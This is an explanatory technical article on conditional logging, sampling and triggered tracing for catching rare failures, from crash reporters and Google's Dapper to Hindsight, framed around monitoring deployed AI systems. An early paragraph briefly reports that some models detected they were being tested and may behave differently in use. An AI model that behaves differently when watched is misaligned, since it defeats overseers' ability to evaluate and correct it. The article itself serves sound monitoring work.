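# Conditional logging and instrumentation of deployed AI systems to capture rare failures

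## What conditional logging is and why rare failures escape ordinary logs

Conditional logging means keeping a detailed record of what a computer system did only when some condition holds, such as an error code, an unusually slow answer, a high score from a classifier, or an instruction from a server. Engineers use it when a system runs too often, or produces too much data each time, for them to keep everything. It began with crash reports in ordinary software. Operators now apply it to driver-assistance systems, chatbots, and AI agents, which are programs where a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a browser or a command line.

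Conditional logging is needed because testing before release has limits. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that such tests mostly take place in controlled settings and that a model can respond differently to the same input at different times. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may also answer safely throughout a small beta test and then reveal dangerous information when it handles billions of requests.

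To address this, they forecast failures by studying the probability that each test query produces a given bad behaviour. The largest of these probabilities grow predictably with the number of queries, which let them predict such behaviours at up to a thousand times the query volume they had tested. But someone has to name the behaviour beforehand, and a forecast estimates risk without describing any particular failure. To study a failure, the operator needs a record of the run in which it happened.

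### Terms

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | One complete use of a system | A conversation with a chatbot, from the first message to the last |
| Log | A series of timestamped entries about events | An agent's log has the entry "14:02:07, warning, search tool timed out" |
| Trace | The linked record of all steps of one run, across every machine or tool it touched | An agent books a flight, and one identifier joins its searches, its model calls and the payment |
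| Instrumentation | Code that engineers add to a system so that it reports what it is doing | A few lines in a car's software write each braking command to memory |
| Trigger | A condition that software checks automatically and that causes it to keep or send a detailed record | An airbag deploys, and the car sends its data to the manufacturer |
| Recall | The share of real failures on which a trigger fires | A chatbot gives 10 dangerous answers and a classifier flags 8 of them: 80% |
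| False positive rate | The share of harmless runs on which a trigger fires | The same classifier flags 5 of every 1,000 harmless conversations: 0.5% |
| Silent failure | A failure that produces no error code, crash or delay | An agent books the wrong date and reports success |
| Remote configuration | Changing what a deployed system records from a server, without reinstalling the system | For one week, a manufacturer has its cars save clips of roundabouts |

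For ordinary software, these terms have fairly settled meanings. The *Glossary* of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that supplies common tools for this work, defines a log record as data with a timestamp and a severity, and a trace as a graph of "spans", each a single operation. A log entry on one server may show that a payment failed because of something another server did two seconds earlier for the same customer, but only the trace connects the two events. The vocabulary of AI monitoring is less settled. Rao and colleagues, who drew on three workshops and 87 papers, found that its terms, validated methods and best practices were all still at an early stage.

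### Generating, sending and keeping

An operator who claims to "log 1% of traffic" may be describing any of three decisions: what the system records during a run, what it sends to a central store, or what the operator keeps there and for how long. A car, for example, may record every second of a drive in local memory but send the manufacturer only the half minute around a hard braking, and the manufacturer may delete that clip after ninety days.

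The word "sampled" makes the confusion worse. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* recommends using it for traces that the system processes and exports, but some engineers use it for the data they throw away.

The three decisions require very different amounts of resources. In *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022), a paper on requests that pass through many servers, Zhang, Xie and colleagues argue that writing trace data into a machine's own memory takes few resources, while sending it over the network and receiving, processing and storing it on central machines takes many. The usual tools still tie the decisions together. With head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run, usually at random, whether to record it, and generates no data for the runs it skips. With tail sampling, the software generates and sends data for every run, and a collector chooses at the end which runs to keep. This saves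 storage but not the work of generating and sending the data, and by the paper's arithmetic it needs a hundred times the collecting capacity of 1% head sampling. A system can also write every run to a temporary buffer and send the contents only after a trigger fires, provided that the trigger fires before new data overwrite the old.

If the instrumentation doesn't record an event, the operator will have nothing to send later, whereas unneeded records can always be deleted. Zhang and colleagues point out that detailed recording that starts when a symptom appears misses the events that led to it. Records can also be deleted before anyone discovers the failure. If an agent books the wrong date and the traveller finds out at the airport six weeks later, a thirty-day retention period will already have erased the trace.

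### A million runs a day

If a service handles 1,000,000 runs a day and one in every 100,000 fails seriously, it has ten serious failures a day. An operator who keeps a random 1% of runs stores 10,000 a day. Each failure has a 1% chance of being kept, so the sample captures on average one failure every ten days.

The average makes this look better than it is, because the operator may wait much longer than ten days for the first one. Let *s* be the share of runs kept and *k* the number of failures so far. The chance that all of them escaped is (1 − *s*)^*k*, and the chance of holding at least one is therefore

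1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*

For a 95% chance of logging at least one failure, (1 − *s*)^*k* must equal 0.05, so *k* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *s*). With *s* = 0.01 this is 2.996 / 0.01005, or 298.1, so the operator needs 299 failures. At ten failures a day, that takes about a month, and on average about 296 of the 299 are not logged.

Many real services keep less than 1% of requests. Zhang and colleagues report that Jaeger, an open-source tracing tool, samples 0.1% of requests by default and that some production systems sample as little as 0.001%. At 0.1%, the formula gives 2,995 failures, which this service would take about ten months to produce, and at 0.001% it gives roughly 300,000, which would take 82 years.

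Random sampling works well for common properties. According to OpenTelemetry, a sampling rate of 1% or lower often represents the rest of a high-volume system's traffic very accurately. If 5% of conversations end in a refusal, a day's sample of 10,000 will estimate that share to within about 0.4 percentage points. But the same sample gives almost no information about an event that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

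### What a clean sample proves

On nine days out of ten, this service's sample will contain no failure at all. It would be natural to read that as good news, and there is a simple rule for how much good news it is. If the true failure rate is *p*, then *n* independent random runs all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such luck solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, and since −ln 0.05 is very nearly 3, the answer is close to

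*p* = 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented it to surgeons as the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk of a complication that has not yet occurred in any of *n* patients. They credit the formula to Hanley and give it for *n* above 30.

For 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 10,000. A service with a million runs a day could have 300 serious failures daily, thirty times the true number here, and still be consistent with that sample. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 would require 300,000 clean runs, which is a month of the 1% sample. At the service's true rate, a month's sample would contain about three failures, so it would probably not be clean.

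The rule also assumes that whoever reads the records can recognise a failure. Suppose a reviewer searches the 10,000 records for error codes and finds none. The bound then applies only to failures that produce error codes, and failures that produce no error code could still occur at any rate. The rule does not hold for runs that a trigger selected, because those runs are not a random sample.

### What a trigger adds

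If the same service instead uses a trigger with 80% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate, the trigger fires on eight of the day's ten failures and about 5,000 of the 999,990 harmless runs. The operator keeps about half as many records as with the random sample but captures eighty times as many failures.

Precision, the share of kept records that contain a real failure, is 8 / 5,008, or about 0.16%. A reviewer has to read about 626 records to find one failure, compared with 100,000 in the random sample. This is a large improvement, but whether it is good enough depends on the use. Storing 5,000 traces a day costs little, but paying people to read them is expensive.

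Better recall would hardly help the reviewers. With the same false positive rate, a trigger that caught every failure would reach a precision of only 0.2%. Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth instead would raise precision to 1.6%, and the rate would have to fall to about 8 in a million for half the records to hold real failures. Harmless runs outnumber failures so heavily that precision depends almost entirely on how often the trigger fires on harmless runs.

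The trigger also misses two failures a day, and these may well differ in kind from the eight it catches. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, a guide for people who build on language models, find a gap in each of the usual selection methods. A classifier favours the problems it can already find, and user feedback misses whatever users do not report. Extreme values, such as a long delay or a high number of tool calls, may have nothing to do with quality. Husain and Shankar advise keeping some random traces in every batch so that unknown kinds of failure can turn up.

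In this example, a 1% baseline sample would catch one of the missed failures every fifty days, which is a weak check. It works much better for more common problems that no trigger describes. A problem that affects one run in a thousand would appear in the sample about ten times a day.

### The chance of ending up with a usable record

A trigger that fires has not yet produced a record that anyone can use. The data must still be in the buffer at that moment, and the record must then reach the store, stay there and be possible to find. The chance of all this is a product:

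P(usable record) = P(trigger fires) × P(data still in the buffer, given that it fired) × P(record kept and findable, given both)

If the trigger's recall is 80% and, for illustration, each of the other two factors is 90%, the operator captures 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 64.8% of failures. That is between six and seven of the ten daily failures. Perfect storage would raise the share only to 72%, and improving both buffers and storage cannot raise it above the trigger's recall of 80%.

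Tesla's crash data are a real example of the same arithmetic. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), which summarizes the US road-safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot driver-assistance system, reports that Tesla largely receives crash data only when a pyrotechnic device has deployed. These devices are airbags, seat-belt pre-tensioners and the part of the hood that protects pedestrians. In national data for 2021, only 18% of police-reported crashes included an airbag deployment. This suggests that most crashes would not set off Tesla's trigger, though the figure doesn't measure the trigger's recall because it covers all makes of car and leaves out the other devices.

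When it does go off, the car still needs a cellular connection and an antenna that survived the impact to report the crash. NHTSA found crashes with Autopilot engaged that the cars had never reported to Tesla over their data link, and concluded that these gaps left the true crash rate uncertain. Even when a record exists, it may lack the data investigators need. NHTSA studied 143 frontal crashes in detail and tried to determine how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact, but the data were insufficient in 34 of them.

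The Tesla case also shows why each factor in the formula is conditional on the ones before it. A mild crash does not set off the trigger, and a crash violent enough to fire the airbags is presumably also more likely to break the antenna. An antenna that works in 99% of all drives may therefore work much less often in the crashes that set off the trigger.

### When to record everything

Sometimes the right choice is to keep all the data. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling when a system produces about 1,000 or more traces a second, but says it may not be worthwhile for one that produces only tens of small traces a second. Sampling may also be inappropriate for operators who need only aggregate figures, which they can compute in advance, or who are forbidden by regulation to drop data.

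By that standard, the service in the example has a weak case for conditional logging. A million runs a day is about 12 a second. If each run leaves 20 kilobytes of text, a full day's record takes 20 gigabytes and includes all ten failures. With full recording, an engineer who later thinks of a better condition can also search old runs for it, whereas conditional logging would not have kept the runs that the old trigger passed over. Selection has running costs too. OpenTelemetry lists the computing it takes, the engineering time to maintain the rules as systems change, and the loss when the rules miss something important, and acknowledges that paying for more recording may be cheaper.

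The usual reason not to keep every record is that each one is too large, or that the operator lacks permission to keep it. Zhang and colleagues cite Facebook, where one traced request generated several megabytes and the company captured about a billion traces a day, which comes to several petabytes. A language model's internal state also takes up far more space than its answers. Rao and colleagues list privacy and security risks among the barriers to monitoring, and mention language models in therapy apps as a case involving private information. OpenTelemetry suggests sending unselected data to low-cost storage in case someone needs it later. That may solve the size problem, but it doesn't help a therapy service that has no right to keep the conversations.

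## Crash reports and sampled instrumentation in ordinary software, 2003 to 2015

Makers of desktop software faced this problem before AI developers did, because they could not collect a record of everything their programs did on millions of customers' computers. By 2003 Netscape, Microsoft and the desktop projects GNOME and KDE had built crash reporters that, with the user's permission, sent the state of the program after it had failed. Liblit, Aiken and colleagues (2003) pointed out in *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* that these reports contained nothing about the events before the crash, and that successful runs sent no report. An engineer who found a strange value in a crashed program therefore could not tell whether it was also common in successful runs.

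### Spreading the checks over all users

Liblit and colleagues proposed adding thousands of small checks to a program and having each user's copy perform a random few of them, a method now called Cooperative Bug Isolation. Each check tests simple conditions, or predicates, such as "this function returned zero" or "this variable is larger than that one". At the end of a run, the program sends a count for each predicate and a note of whether it crashed. The list of counts is the same length however long the program runs, but it doesn't record the order of events.

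The difficulty is choosing the checks at random without slowing the program down. Generating a random number before each check may take longer than the check itself. Performing every hundredth check is cheap but unfair: in a loop with two checks, the program would perform one of them on every fiftieth pass and the other never. Liblit and colleagues instead have the program draw a random countdown to the next check it will perform. If every check has the same independent chance *s* of being chosen, the countdown equals *n* with probability

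P(*n*) = (1 − *s*)^(*n* − 1) × *s*

This is the geometric distribution, with mean 1/*s*. At a rate of 1 in 100, the program skips an average of 99 checks before performing one.

The countdown also shows in advance when there is nothing to do. The instrumentation tool makes two copies of each function, one with the checks and one without them. If the countdown stands at 60 and the next stretch of code has at most five checks, the program runs the bare copy and subtracts the checks it passed. Most code therefore runs almost at full speed. The extra running time in four of the programs they measured was:

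| Program | Every check | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| bc (calculator) | 13% | 6% | 0.5% |
| ijpeg (image compression) | 146% | 17% | 5% |
| bh (physics simulation) | 181% | 30% | 10% |
| go (plays the board game) | 17% | 46% | 26% |

The checks in bc compare variables, while those in the other three guard against memory errors. Sampling does not always save time. In go, managing the countdown took longer than performing every check.

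At such low rates, the method needs many runs. If an event happens in one run in 100 and the program performs the relevant check one time in 1,000, it takes 230,258 runs to have a 90% chance of observing the event at least once. Microsoft sold sixty million Office XP licences in the product's first year, and Liblit and colleagues noted that if each licensee opened Word twice a week, they would produce 230,258 runs every nineteen minutes.

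The researchers did not have a large user base for their experiments, so they generated the runs with scripts. The first program they tested was ccrypt, an encryption tool with a known bug. It crashed in 88 of 2,990 runs. The instrumentation tracked 1,710 predicates about the results of function calls, and only two were observed to be true in crashed runs but never in successful ones. One meant that the output file already existed, and the other meant that the user's reply to a confirmation prompt was missing because the input had ended. The programmer had forgotten to handle a missing reply.

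This kind of elimination works only if the condition always leads to a crash. The fault in bc, which had been there since at least 1992, was a buffer overrun, meaning that the program wrote past the end of the memory it had reserved. A program can survive an overrun, and 66 of the 320 runs in which the sampled checks detected one ended normally. Liblit and colleagues therefore used logistic regression, a statistical model, to predict crashes from as few of the 30,150 counts as possible. The five strongest predictors all concerned one variable on one line of the 8,910-line program. The predicate that described the overrun exactly ranked 240th, so an engineer still had to work out what the top five had in common.

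### Scoring the conditions

Most programs have several bugs, and there the regression did badly. It favoured conditions that accompany many kinds of failure, such as a long command line, and these don't lead an engineer to any particular bug. Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2005), in *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, replaced it with a score for each predicate *P*:

Failure(*P*) = failed runs with *P* true / all runs with *P* true

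Context(*P*) = failed runs in which the program checked *P* / all runs in which it checked *P*

Increase(*P*) = Failure(*P*) − Context(*P*)

Suppose the program checked *P* in 100 failed and 900 successful runs, and *P* was true in 50 of each. Failure is 50/100 = 0.5, Context is 100/1,000 = 0.1, and Increase is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The failure rate is 40 percentage points higher in runs where *P* was true than in all runs that checked *P*.

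The subtraction removes conditions that merely accompany a crash that was already going to happen. If a program sets *x* to zero on a path that always ends in a crash, "*x* is zero" has a Failure score of 1.0. But every run that reaches this check crashes, so Context is also 1.0 and Increase is 0.

Increase alone is a poor way to rank the predicates that remain, because the highest values often belong to conditions that explain ten or twenty failures out of thousands. Liblit and colleagues combined it with the number of failures that the predicate covers, F(*P*), out of all failures, NumF:

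Importance(*P*) = 2 / (1/Increase(*P*) + log NumF / log F(*P*))

In the example, if the program failed 100 times in all, Importance is 2 / (2.5 + 1.18), or about 0.54. The algorithm picks the predicate with the highest score, discards every run in which it was true, and ranks the remaining predicates again. This imitates fixing the most important bug first, and it lets predictors of rarer bugs move to the top of the ranking.

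They tested this on five programs with about 32,000 random inputs each. For Rhythmbox, a music player, it reduced 857,384 predicates to 15, which led to two serious bugs after several hours' work on each. In exif, an image tool, it led to three previously unknown crashing bugs, and the cause of each took less than twenty minutes to find and verify. The developers of both programs confirmed the bugs. Across all the experiments, the stack trace (the list of active functions in an ordinary crash report) helped find the cause in only about half the cases.

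The most useful result for rare failures is that the method needed only 10 to 40 failed runs in which the telling predicate was recorded as true to isolate each bug in the study. The rarest bug, in exif, caused 21 failures in 33,000 runs, and isolating it took 21,000 runs. The service in the earlier example, with ten serious failures a day, would supply 10 to 40 such cases in one to four days if it performed the right check every time. If each run reached the check once and the service performed it 1 time in 100, collecting them would take 100 to 400 days.

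Liblit and colleagues reduced this problem by setting each check's sampling rate according to how often its code runs. Their programs always performed checks that a run was likely to reach fewer than 100 times, and sampled those in the busiest code at a rate of at least 1 in 100. This helps with failures in seldom-used code, but much less when the condition that indicates the failure holds on only one pass out of thousands through a busy loop.

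### Asking the next computer for more

Cooperative Bug Isolation puts instrumentation on every user's computer, although few users will encounter a failure. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) gives this as a reason to avoid the method. In a 30-day study of Microsoft's MSN Explorer, fewer than 1% of users encountered any error, and fewer than a quarter of those encountered a second. Windows Error Reporting, which Microsoft had run since 1999, therefore adds almost nothing to a run without errors. It creates a report when a program crashes, an installation fails, or a program ignores the user's input for five seconds. Programmers can also add their own triggers, for example when a task takes longer than expected.

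The system groups reports that probably come from the same bug into "buckets". The user's computer labels each crash with details such as the program's name and version, the module that failed, and the position of the instruction at which it crashed. Two computers that crash at the same instruction in the same version of a program normally produce the same label. If Microsoft collects more data, its servers refine the grouping with about 500 rules. Some of these search the memory for the function most likely to be at fault and skip functions that are never at fault, such as the standard memory-copying routine.

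Once the user agrees to a report, the computer first sends only the label. In over 90% of cases, Microsoft already has enough data on that bucket and the exchange ends there. Otherwise, the computer fetches a list of the data Microsoft wants, uploads that data, and checks for a known fix. The upload is usually a "minidump", which contains the active functions, a list of loaded modules and small parts of memory.

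If a minidump doesn't explain the bug, a programmer can request more data for that bucket alone. The server normally answers each label with a fixed web page. The programmer's request deletes that page, so the next computers to send the same label receive instructions to collect more. The extra data may include the full memory, named files such as logs, or system settings. The server can also turn on extra recording for a program's next run, for example to note which code reserved each block of memory and find blocks that it never released. Carmakers later sent comparable instructions to their fleets.

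In one count, 1,503 buckets had a special request for full memory dumps. By default the system tries to collect only three dumps per bucket every 30 days, but one team gathered 100,000 for a single bucket to debug a set of hangs.

A follow-up request may come after the data from the first failure is gone. Windows XP saved only a minidump by default when the operating system's core crashed. Microsoft could change the setting afterwards, but that computer might never crash in the same way again. Windows Vista instead saves a complete dump of the core's memory on the user's disk and sends Microsoft a small extract. If Microsoft needs more, it can then ask for the complete dump from that crash. This separates recording from sending, as a temporary buffer does, but the dump records the state at the crash without a full history of what led up to it.

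By 2009 about a billion computers ran the reporting software. Microsoft handled their reports with some 60 servers, which could process more than 100 million reports a day. During Vista's beta releases, its programmers fixed 5,000 bugs that testing had missed and the system had isolated. Other tools had already helped them fix over 100,000 others.

The large number of reports also partly made up for the lack of data from successful runs. When many reports listed a reputable part of Windows as the source of an error, Glerum and colleagues found that 96% of the affected computers had a particular company's device driver, which was much less common in reports of all other errors. The company eventually found the bug in its own code.

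The figures are less encouraging for rare failures. Programmers work through the buckets from largest to smallest, and in four Office programs the last quarter of reports was spread over 88% to 93% of the buckets. As many as 37% of PowerPoint reports may also have been in the wrong bucket, including 6% that were each alone in a bucket. Glerum and colleagues counted each of these lone reports as a grouping error, because in their experience real bugs always occur more than once. That may be a fair assumption with a billion computers, but a smaller operator who adopted it would discard the rare failures it most needs to examine.

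Glerum and colleagues estimate that users submitted 40% to 50% of reports on Windows XP and 70% to 80% on Vista, where they could consent once to sending all future reports. User consent is therefore a separate factor with a large effect in the earlier formula for a usable record.

### Following a failure backwards

Neither system gives an engineer an ordered account of the steps that led to a crash. *Holmes* describes a debugging tool of the same name that comes closer, by recording the paths a program takes through its code and finding those that correlate with failure. The tool's adaptive version focuses later recording on the suspected bug, which takes less time and memory than recording paths everywhere.

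Kasikci, Schubert and colleagues (2015), in *Failure Sketching*, built Gist, a system that produces a short diagram of a failure's cause, called a failure sketch. For example, one part of a program may delete a lock that another part, running at the same time, still needs. The second part then crashes when it tries to release the lock. A stack trace shows the line that crashed but not the deletion, which happened elsewhere. The sketch shows the few relevant statements from both parts in time order, so the deletion appears just before the crash.

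Gist begins with one ordinary failure report. A server analyses the program's source code and works backwards from the crash to find every statement that could have affected it (the backward slice). This step alone reduces the later tracking by a factor of about 20. The server then instructs other users' computers to track a small part of the slice near the crash, and widens that part step by step if the cause lies further back.

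The computers record two kinds of information. Intel Processor Trace, a feature of some Intel chips, records which statements ran, and the server drops those that did not. Hardware watchpoints make a processor report each time a program reads or writes a chosen place in memory, which shows the values and the order of access. Each processor has a limited number of watchpoints, so Gist divides the places to watch among several computers. Gist then compares failed runs with successful ones to find the differences that best predict the crash.

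Gist's main advantage is its low overhead. Kasikci and colleagues report that tracking a program's path in software can make it up to 15 times slower, while Processor Trace adds about 40% when it records everything and about 2% when it records only the relevant statements. They define an accurate sketch as one that keeps all the relevant information and leaves out the rest. They tested Gist on a set of known bugs so that the sketches could be compared with known causes, but this is an easier test than diagnosing a failure that no engineer has yet explained.

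Even with low overhead, the operator has to wait for another failure. Instructions sent to every computer can capture the next occurrence, but if they go to only 1% of computers, chosen at random, the wait is as long as with a 1% random sample. Dividing the watchpoints lengthens the wait because each recurrence then provides only part of the data. If the server has to widen its instructions three times, the operator has to wait for more failures after each change.

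### Failures that announce themselves and recur

All three designs depend on a signal that something went wrong. Cooperative Bug Isolation needs a label of success or failure for every run, Windows Error Reporting starts with an event that the computer can detect, and Gist starts with a failure report. The operating system already supplies this signal for crashes.

Liblit and colleagues put nine bugs into MOSS, a service that detects plagiarism in software, and one of them caused wrong output without a crash. They found its cause with the same scores they used for the others, but only because they also ran a correct version of MOSS on every input and compared the results to tell which runs had failed. An operator rarely has a correct version of the system it is trying to repair, and none exists for an AI agent that reports success after booking the wrong date.

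The designs also need the failure to happen again. Kasikci and colleagues list gathering enough information from rare failures as one of their main challenges, and the scores used by Liblit and colleagues require at least ten examples. Software sold in millions of identical copies often provides enough examples, because the same instruction fails on many computers and the reports get the same label. A follow-up request has nothing to match if a failure happens only once or takes a different form each time.

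## Tracing requests across many machines, 2010 to 2023

A crash dump comes from one computer, but a request to a large web service passes through many machines, each working on many requests at once, so there is no single computer to examine. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a Google search, which could need thousands of machines and separate services for spelling, images, news and advertisements. An engineer who saw that searches were slow might not know which services had taken part. Dapper, which Google had by then run for over two years, combined records of the work each machine did for a request into one trace.

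### How a trace is put together

Dapper gives each incoming request a trace identifier, a 64-bit number that is almost certainly unique. It records each operation within the request, usually a call from one machine to another, as a span with its own identifier and that of its parent, the span that caused it. If server A calls B and C, and C then calls D and E, the spans for D and E have A's call to C as their parent. Each machine logs its own part of the request under the shared trace identifier. Dapper uses that identifier to gather the records and the parent identifiers to arrange the spans in a tree.

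Tracing a request this way requires its identifiers to travel with it. Google's programs nearly all used the same few libraries for calling other machines and scheduling work, so Dapper's developers put the instrumentation there. It took fewer than 1,000 lines of C++, and most applications needed no changes. Dapper could not follow a request where a program used unusual methods to pass work along, and 73 applications out of thousands needed some manual work. The alternative, inferring from the timing of messages which ones belonged together, requires no changes to the programs but needs more data and is less precise.

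Each machine writes its spans to a local file. A background program collects them and sends them to a central database, which stores each trace as one row with a column for every span. The median delay before data reached the database was under 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time the slowest 2% of the data could take many hours.

A tree with a missing piece can mislead an engineer. Without the span for D, the engineer sees that C took four seconds to answer but not that C spent most of that time waiting for D. Zhang and colleagues, whose system Hindsight comes later in this section, treat a trace as effectively useless for troubleshooting once any machine has dropped its part. This standard is strict, since a trace that lacks one healthy branch may still show where an error began, but the engineer can't tell from the trace whether the missing branch was healthy.

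Small losses on individual machines also add up quickly. If a request visits 20 machines and each independently loses 1% of its data, 0.99^20, or about 82%, of traces are complete. If each machine loses 10%, only about 12% of traces are complete.

### One request in 1,024

Dapper did not trace every request, because that slowed the service down. Sigelman and colleagues measured the effect on a group of machines that ran web search:

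| Requests traced | Change in average delay | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.4% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.1% | −0.08% |
| 1 in 1,024 | −0.2% | −0.06% |

The measurement error was 2.5% for delay and 0.15% for throughput, so the last two rows show no detectable effect.

The first version of Dapper traced one in every 1,024 requests throughout Google. This rate suited busy services but could miss important events in quiet ones, which could have handled a much higher rate. Google was therefore introducing a scheme that set a target number of traces per unit of time and adjusted the sampling probability to meet it. Dapper stored that probability with each trace so that analysts could still estimate how often an event occurred across all traffic.

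The sampled data still came to more than a terabyte a day, so Google sampled it again before storing it. For each span, the collecting software hashed the trace identifier to a number between 0 and 1 and kept the span if the number was below a threshold. All spans of a trace share the same identifier and therefore the same number, so the database received either the whole trace or none of it, even though the spans came from thousands of machines that did not coordinate with one another.

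Sigelman and colleagues argued that low sampling rates did little harm in busy services, because a notable pattern that appears once "will surface thousands of times". That is a reasonable assumption for slow searches. But the earlier example service has only ten serious failures a day, so at this rate it would take about ten months to be fairly sure of catching one.

A separate Google service collected error reports from running programs and linked each report to the request's trace if Dapper had sampled that request. At Dapper's original sampling rate, about 1,023 of every 1,024 reports would have had no trace to link to. Sigelman and colleagues acknowledge that Dapper had generally been more useful for performance problems than for finding faults.

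A sampled trace could also fail to show what caused a problem. For privacy, Dapper stored the names of the functions that machines called but not the data they passed, unless a developer chose to add some. A request may also be slow only because it waited in a queue behind others, and Dapper probably did not keep the traces of those other requests, which would show the cause.

### What head and tail sampling pay for

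Dapper's random choice is a form of head sampling, in which the first machine decides whether to record a request and a flag sent with the request carries that decision to every later machine. OpenTelemetry describes a common variant that computes the decision from the trace identifier, much as Dapper's second selection did. Head sampling adds little overhead, but it captures rare failures only in proportion to the sampling rate.

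Tail sampling lets the operator choose which traces to keep based on their outcomes. A 2022 OpenTelemetry guide gives a configuration that keeps every trace with an error, plus a random 25% of the rest as a baseline sample. But the collector has to receive data on every request and determine when each trace is finished.

The collector can't know for certain that a trace is complete, because any machine may add another span at any time. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) describes software that waits 30 seconds by default and holds up to 50,000 traces in memory. Those settings can handle about 1,667 new traces a second; a busier service needs more memory or a shorter wait. If a span arrives after the collector has discarded the rest of its trace, the collector can look up its earlier decision, but only if the operator has turned on a separate cache for decisions. *Tail-based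 sampling*, a guide from the monitoring software maker Grafana, warns that Grafana's collector splits longer-running traces into several. This is a bigger problem for AI agents than for web requests, because an agent's task can last for hours.

All spans of a trace must also reach the same collector. An operator with several collectors needs an extra step that routes spans by trace identifier, so the system sends and receives each span twice. Grafana notes that this can significantly increase processor use. According to OpenTelemetry, a large installation may need dozens or hundreds of machines for tail sampling, and may have to switch to simpler sampling if those machines can't keep up.

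An operator who keeps all slow traces can suddenly have to collect a large share of traffic when the network is already congested. Zhang and colleagues found that some commercial services set low limits on how much data they accept for tail sampling, in one case under 34 spans a second from each machine. Above the limit, these services switch to head sampling or drop spans without regard to which trace they belong to.

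OpenTelemetry now also has a mode that evaluates each batch of spans as it arrives. If a batch contains an error, the collector can immediately mark the trace to be kept. This mode doesn't re-evaluate earlier batches, so it works poorly for conditions that depend on the whole trace, such as the total time between the first span and the last.

### Hindsight, step by step

Zhang and colleagues wanted to choose traces by outcome without sending all of them to a collector. They proposed retroactive sampling, which they compare to a dashboard camera that saves its recent footage after a jolt. They implemented it in Hindsight, which they described in the 2022 preprint and presented at NSDI, a networked systems conference, in 2023.

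Suppose a request passes through machines A, B and C, and C returns an error. Hindsight reserves a block of memory on each machine, 1 gigabyte by default, and divides it into 32-kilobyte buffers. While A works on the request, the application copies its records into an empty buffer, which holds data from only that request. Each thread (a sequence of work that runs alongside others in the same program) writes to its own buffer, so threads rarely have to wait for one another, and writing a 32-byte event takes about 8 nanoseconds.

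A small background program on the same machine keeps track of the buffers. Zhang and colleagues call it an agent, but it is unrelated to AI agents. When the application has filled a buffer or finished its work on the request, it gives the agent the trace identifier and the buffer's position. The agent adds both to an index without reading the data. For most requests, the data then stay in memory until Hindsight reuses the space.

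As the request moves from machine A to machine B, it carries A's address, which B's agent stores as a "breadcrumb". When the request moves on to machine C, C's agent stores B's address in the same way. An application can also leave a breadcrumb that points forward, to a machine it is about to call.

When C detects the error, the application calls Hindsight's trigger function with the trace identifier and the trigger's name. C's agent protects the request's buffers from deletion and notifies a central service, the coordinator, that B was also involved. The coordinator contacts B, whose agent protects its own buffers and returns the breadcrumb that points to A. Once A's agent has protected its buffers too, the agents can send all three parts of the trace to the central store when the network has spare capacity. If the request is still running, it carries the trigger with it so that later machines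 also keep their data.

At about 100 triggers a second, the coordinator took less than 13 milliseconds to follow a trail of breadcrumbs, even for requests that had visited many machines. If a request had split into parallel branches, the coordinator could follow them simultaneously.

Each agent starts deleting data when the index reaches 80% of the memory's capacity. It removes the trace that has gone unused for longest, skipping any that a trigger has selected. It deletes everything the machine holds for that trace, since a partial trace would have little value.

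The separate memory also helps when an application crashes. Ordinary tracing libraries keep unsent data inside the application, so a crash destroys them, whereas Hindsight's agent keeps running and can still send what the application wrote. If the operating system or hardware fails, the data are lost. If the agent itself crashes, the data stay in memory, but Hindsight has no procedure to recover them, and the coordinator can't follow breadcrumbs past that machine.

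### Triggers and the runs before them

Hindsight supplies three triggers. An exception trigger fires when a program reports an error. A percentile trigger receives a measurement from every run, such as its duration, and fires when the value exceeds a chosen percentile of the values received so far. A category trigger receives a label, such as the function the user called, and fires when that label's frequency is below a set threshold. Checking a category took under 50 nanoseconds. Checking a percentile took longer, from about 0.3 microseconds for the 99th to as much as 1.1 microseconds for the 99.99th, because the trigger has to store more values.

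A percentile trigger set to the 99th percentile fires on about 1% of runs even on a day without failures, which is 10,000 traces per million runs. If serious failures take no longer than other runs, it catches only about 1% of them, no better than a random sample of the same size. The category trigger has a similar weakness, because a rare label may be harmless and a failure may have a common label. Developers can replace these conditions with their own, since any program that has the trace identifier can call the trigger function.

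The function also accepts the identifiers of other runs, which addresses the queue problem that Sigelman and colleagues had described. A component called a trigger set keeps a list of the last *N* runs that passed a given point. When the trigger fires, Hindsight collects those runs along with the one that fired it.

Zhang and colleagues tested Hindsight on the Hadoop Distributed File System, which stores files across many machines and tracks them from one central server. They sent it a steady stream of small reads and, after 21 seconds, a burst of ten resource-intensive requests to create files. The trigger fired when a request's waiting time exceeded the 99.99th percentile, and Hindsight then collected the ten preceding requests. The trigger first fired on a read that had been stuck behind one of the file-creation requests, and that file-creation request was among the ten that Hindsight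 recovered. By the end, Hindsight had captured all ten file-creation requests and 17 others.

A tail sampler would have difficulty with this because it assigns traces to collectors by identifier. The slow read and the request that delayed it may go to different collectors, neither of which has data on the other's traces.

### When triggers fire too often

A badly chosen trigger can fire on half of all requests. Hindsight limits the damage by giving each trigger its own queue and rate limit. If a trigger exceeds its limit, the local agent discards the excess firings before informing the coordinator. When an agent can't send data fast enough, it divides its capacity among the queues according to weights set by the operator, so frequent triggers don't crowd out rare ones.

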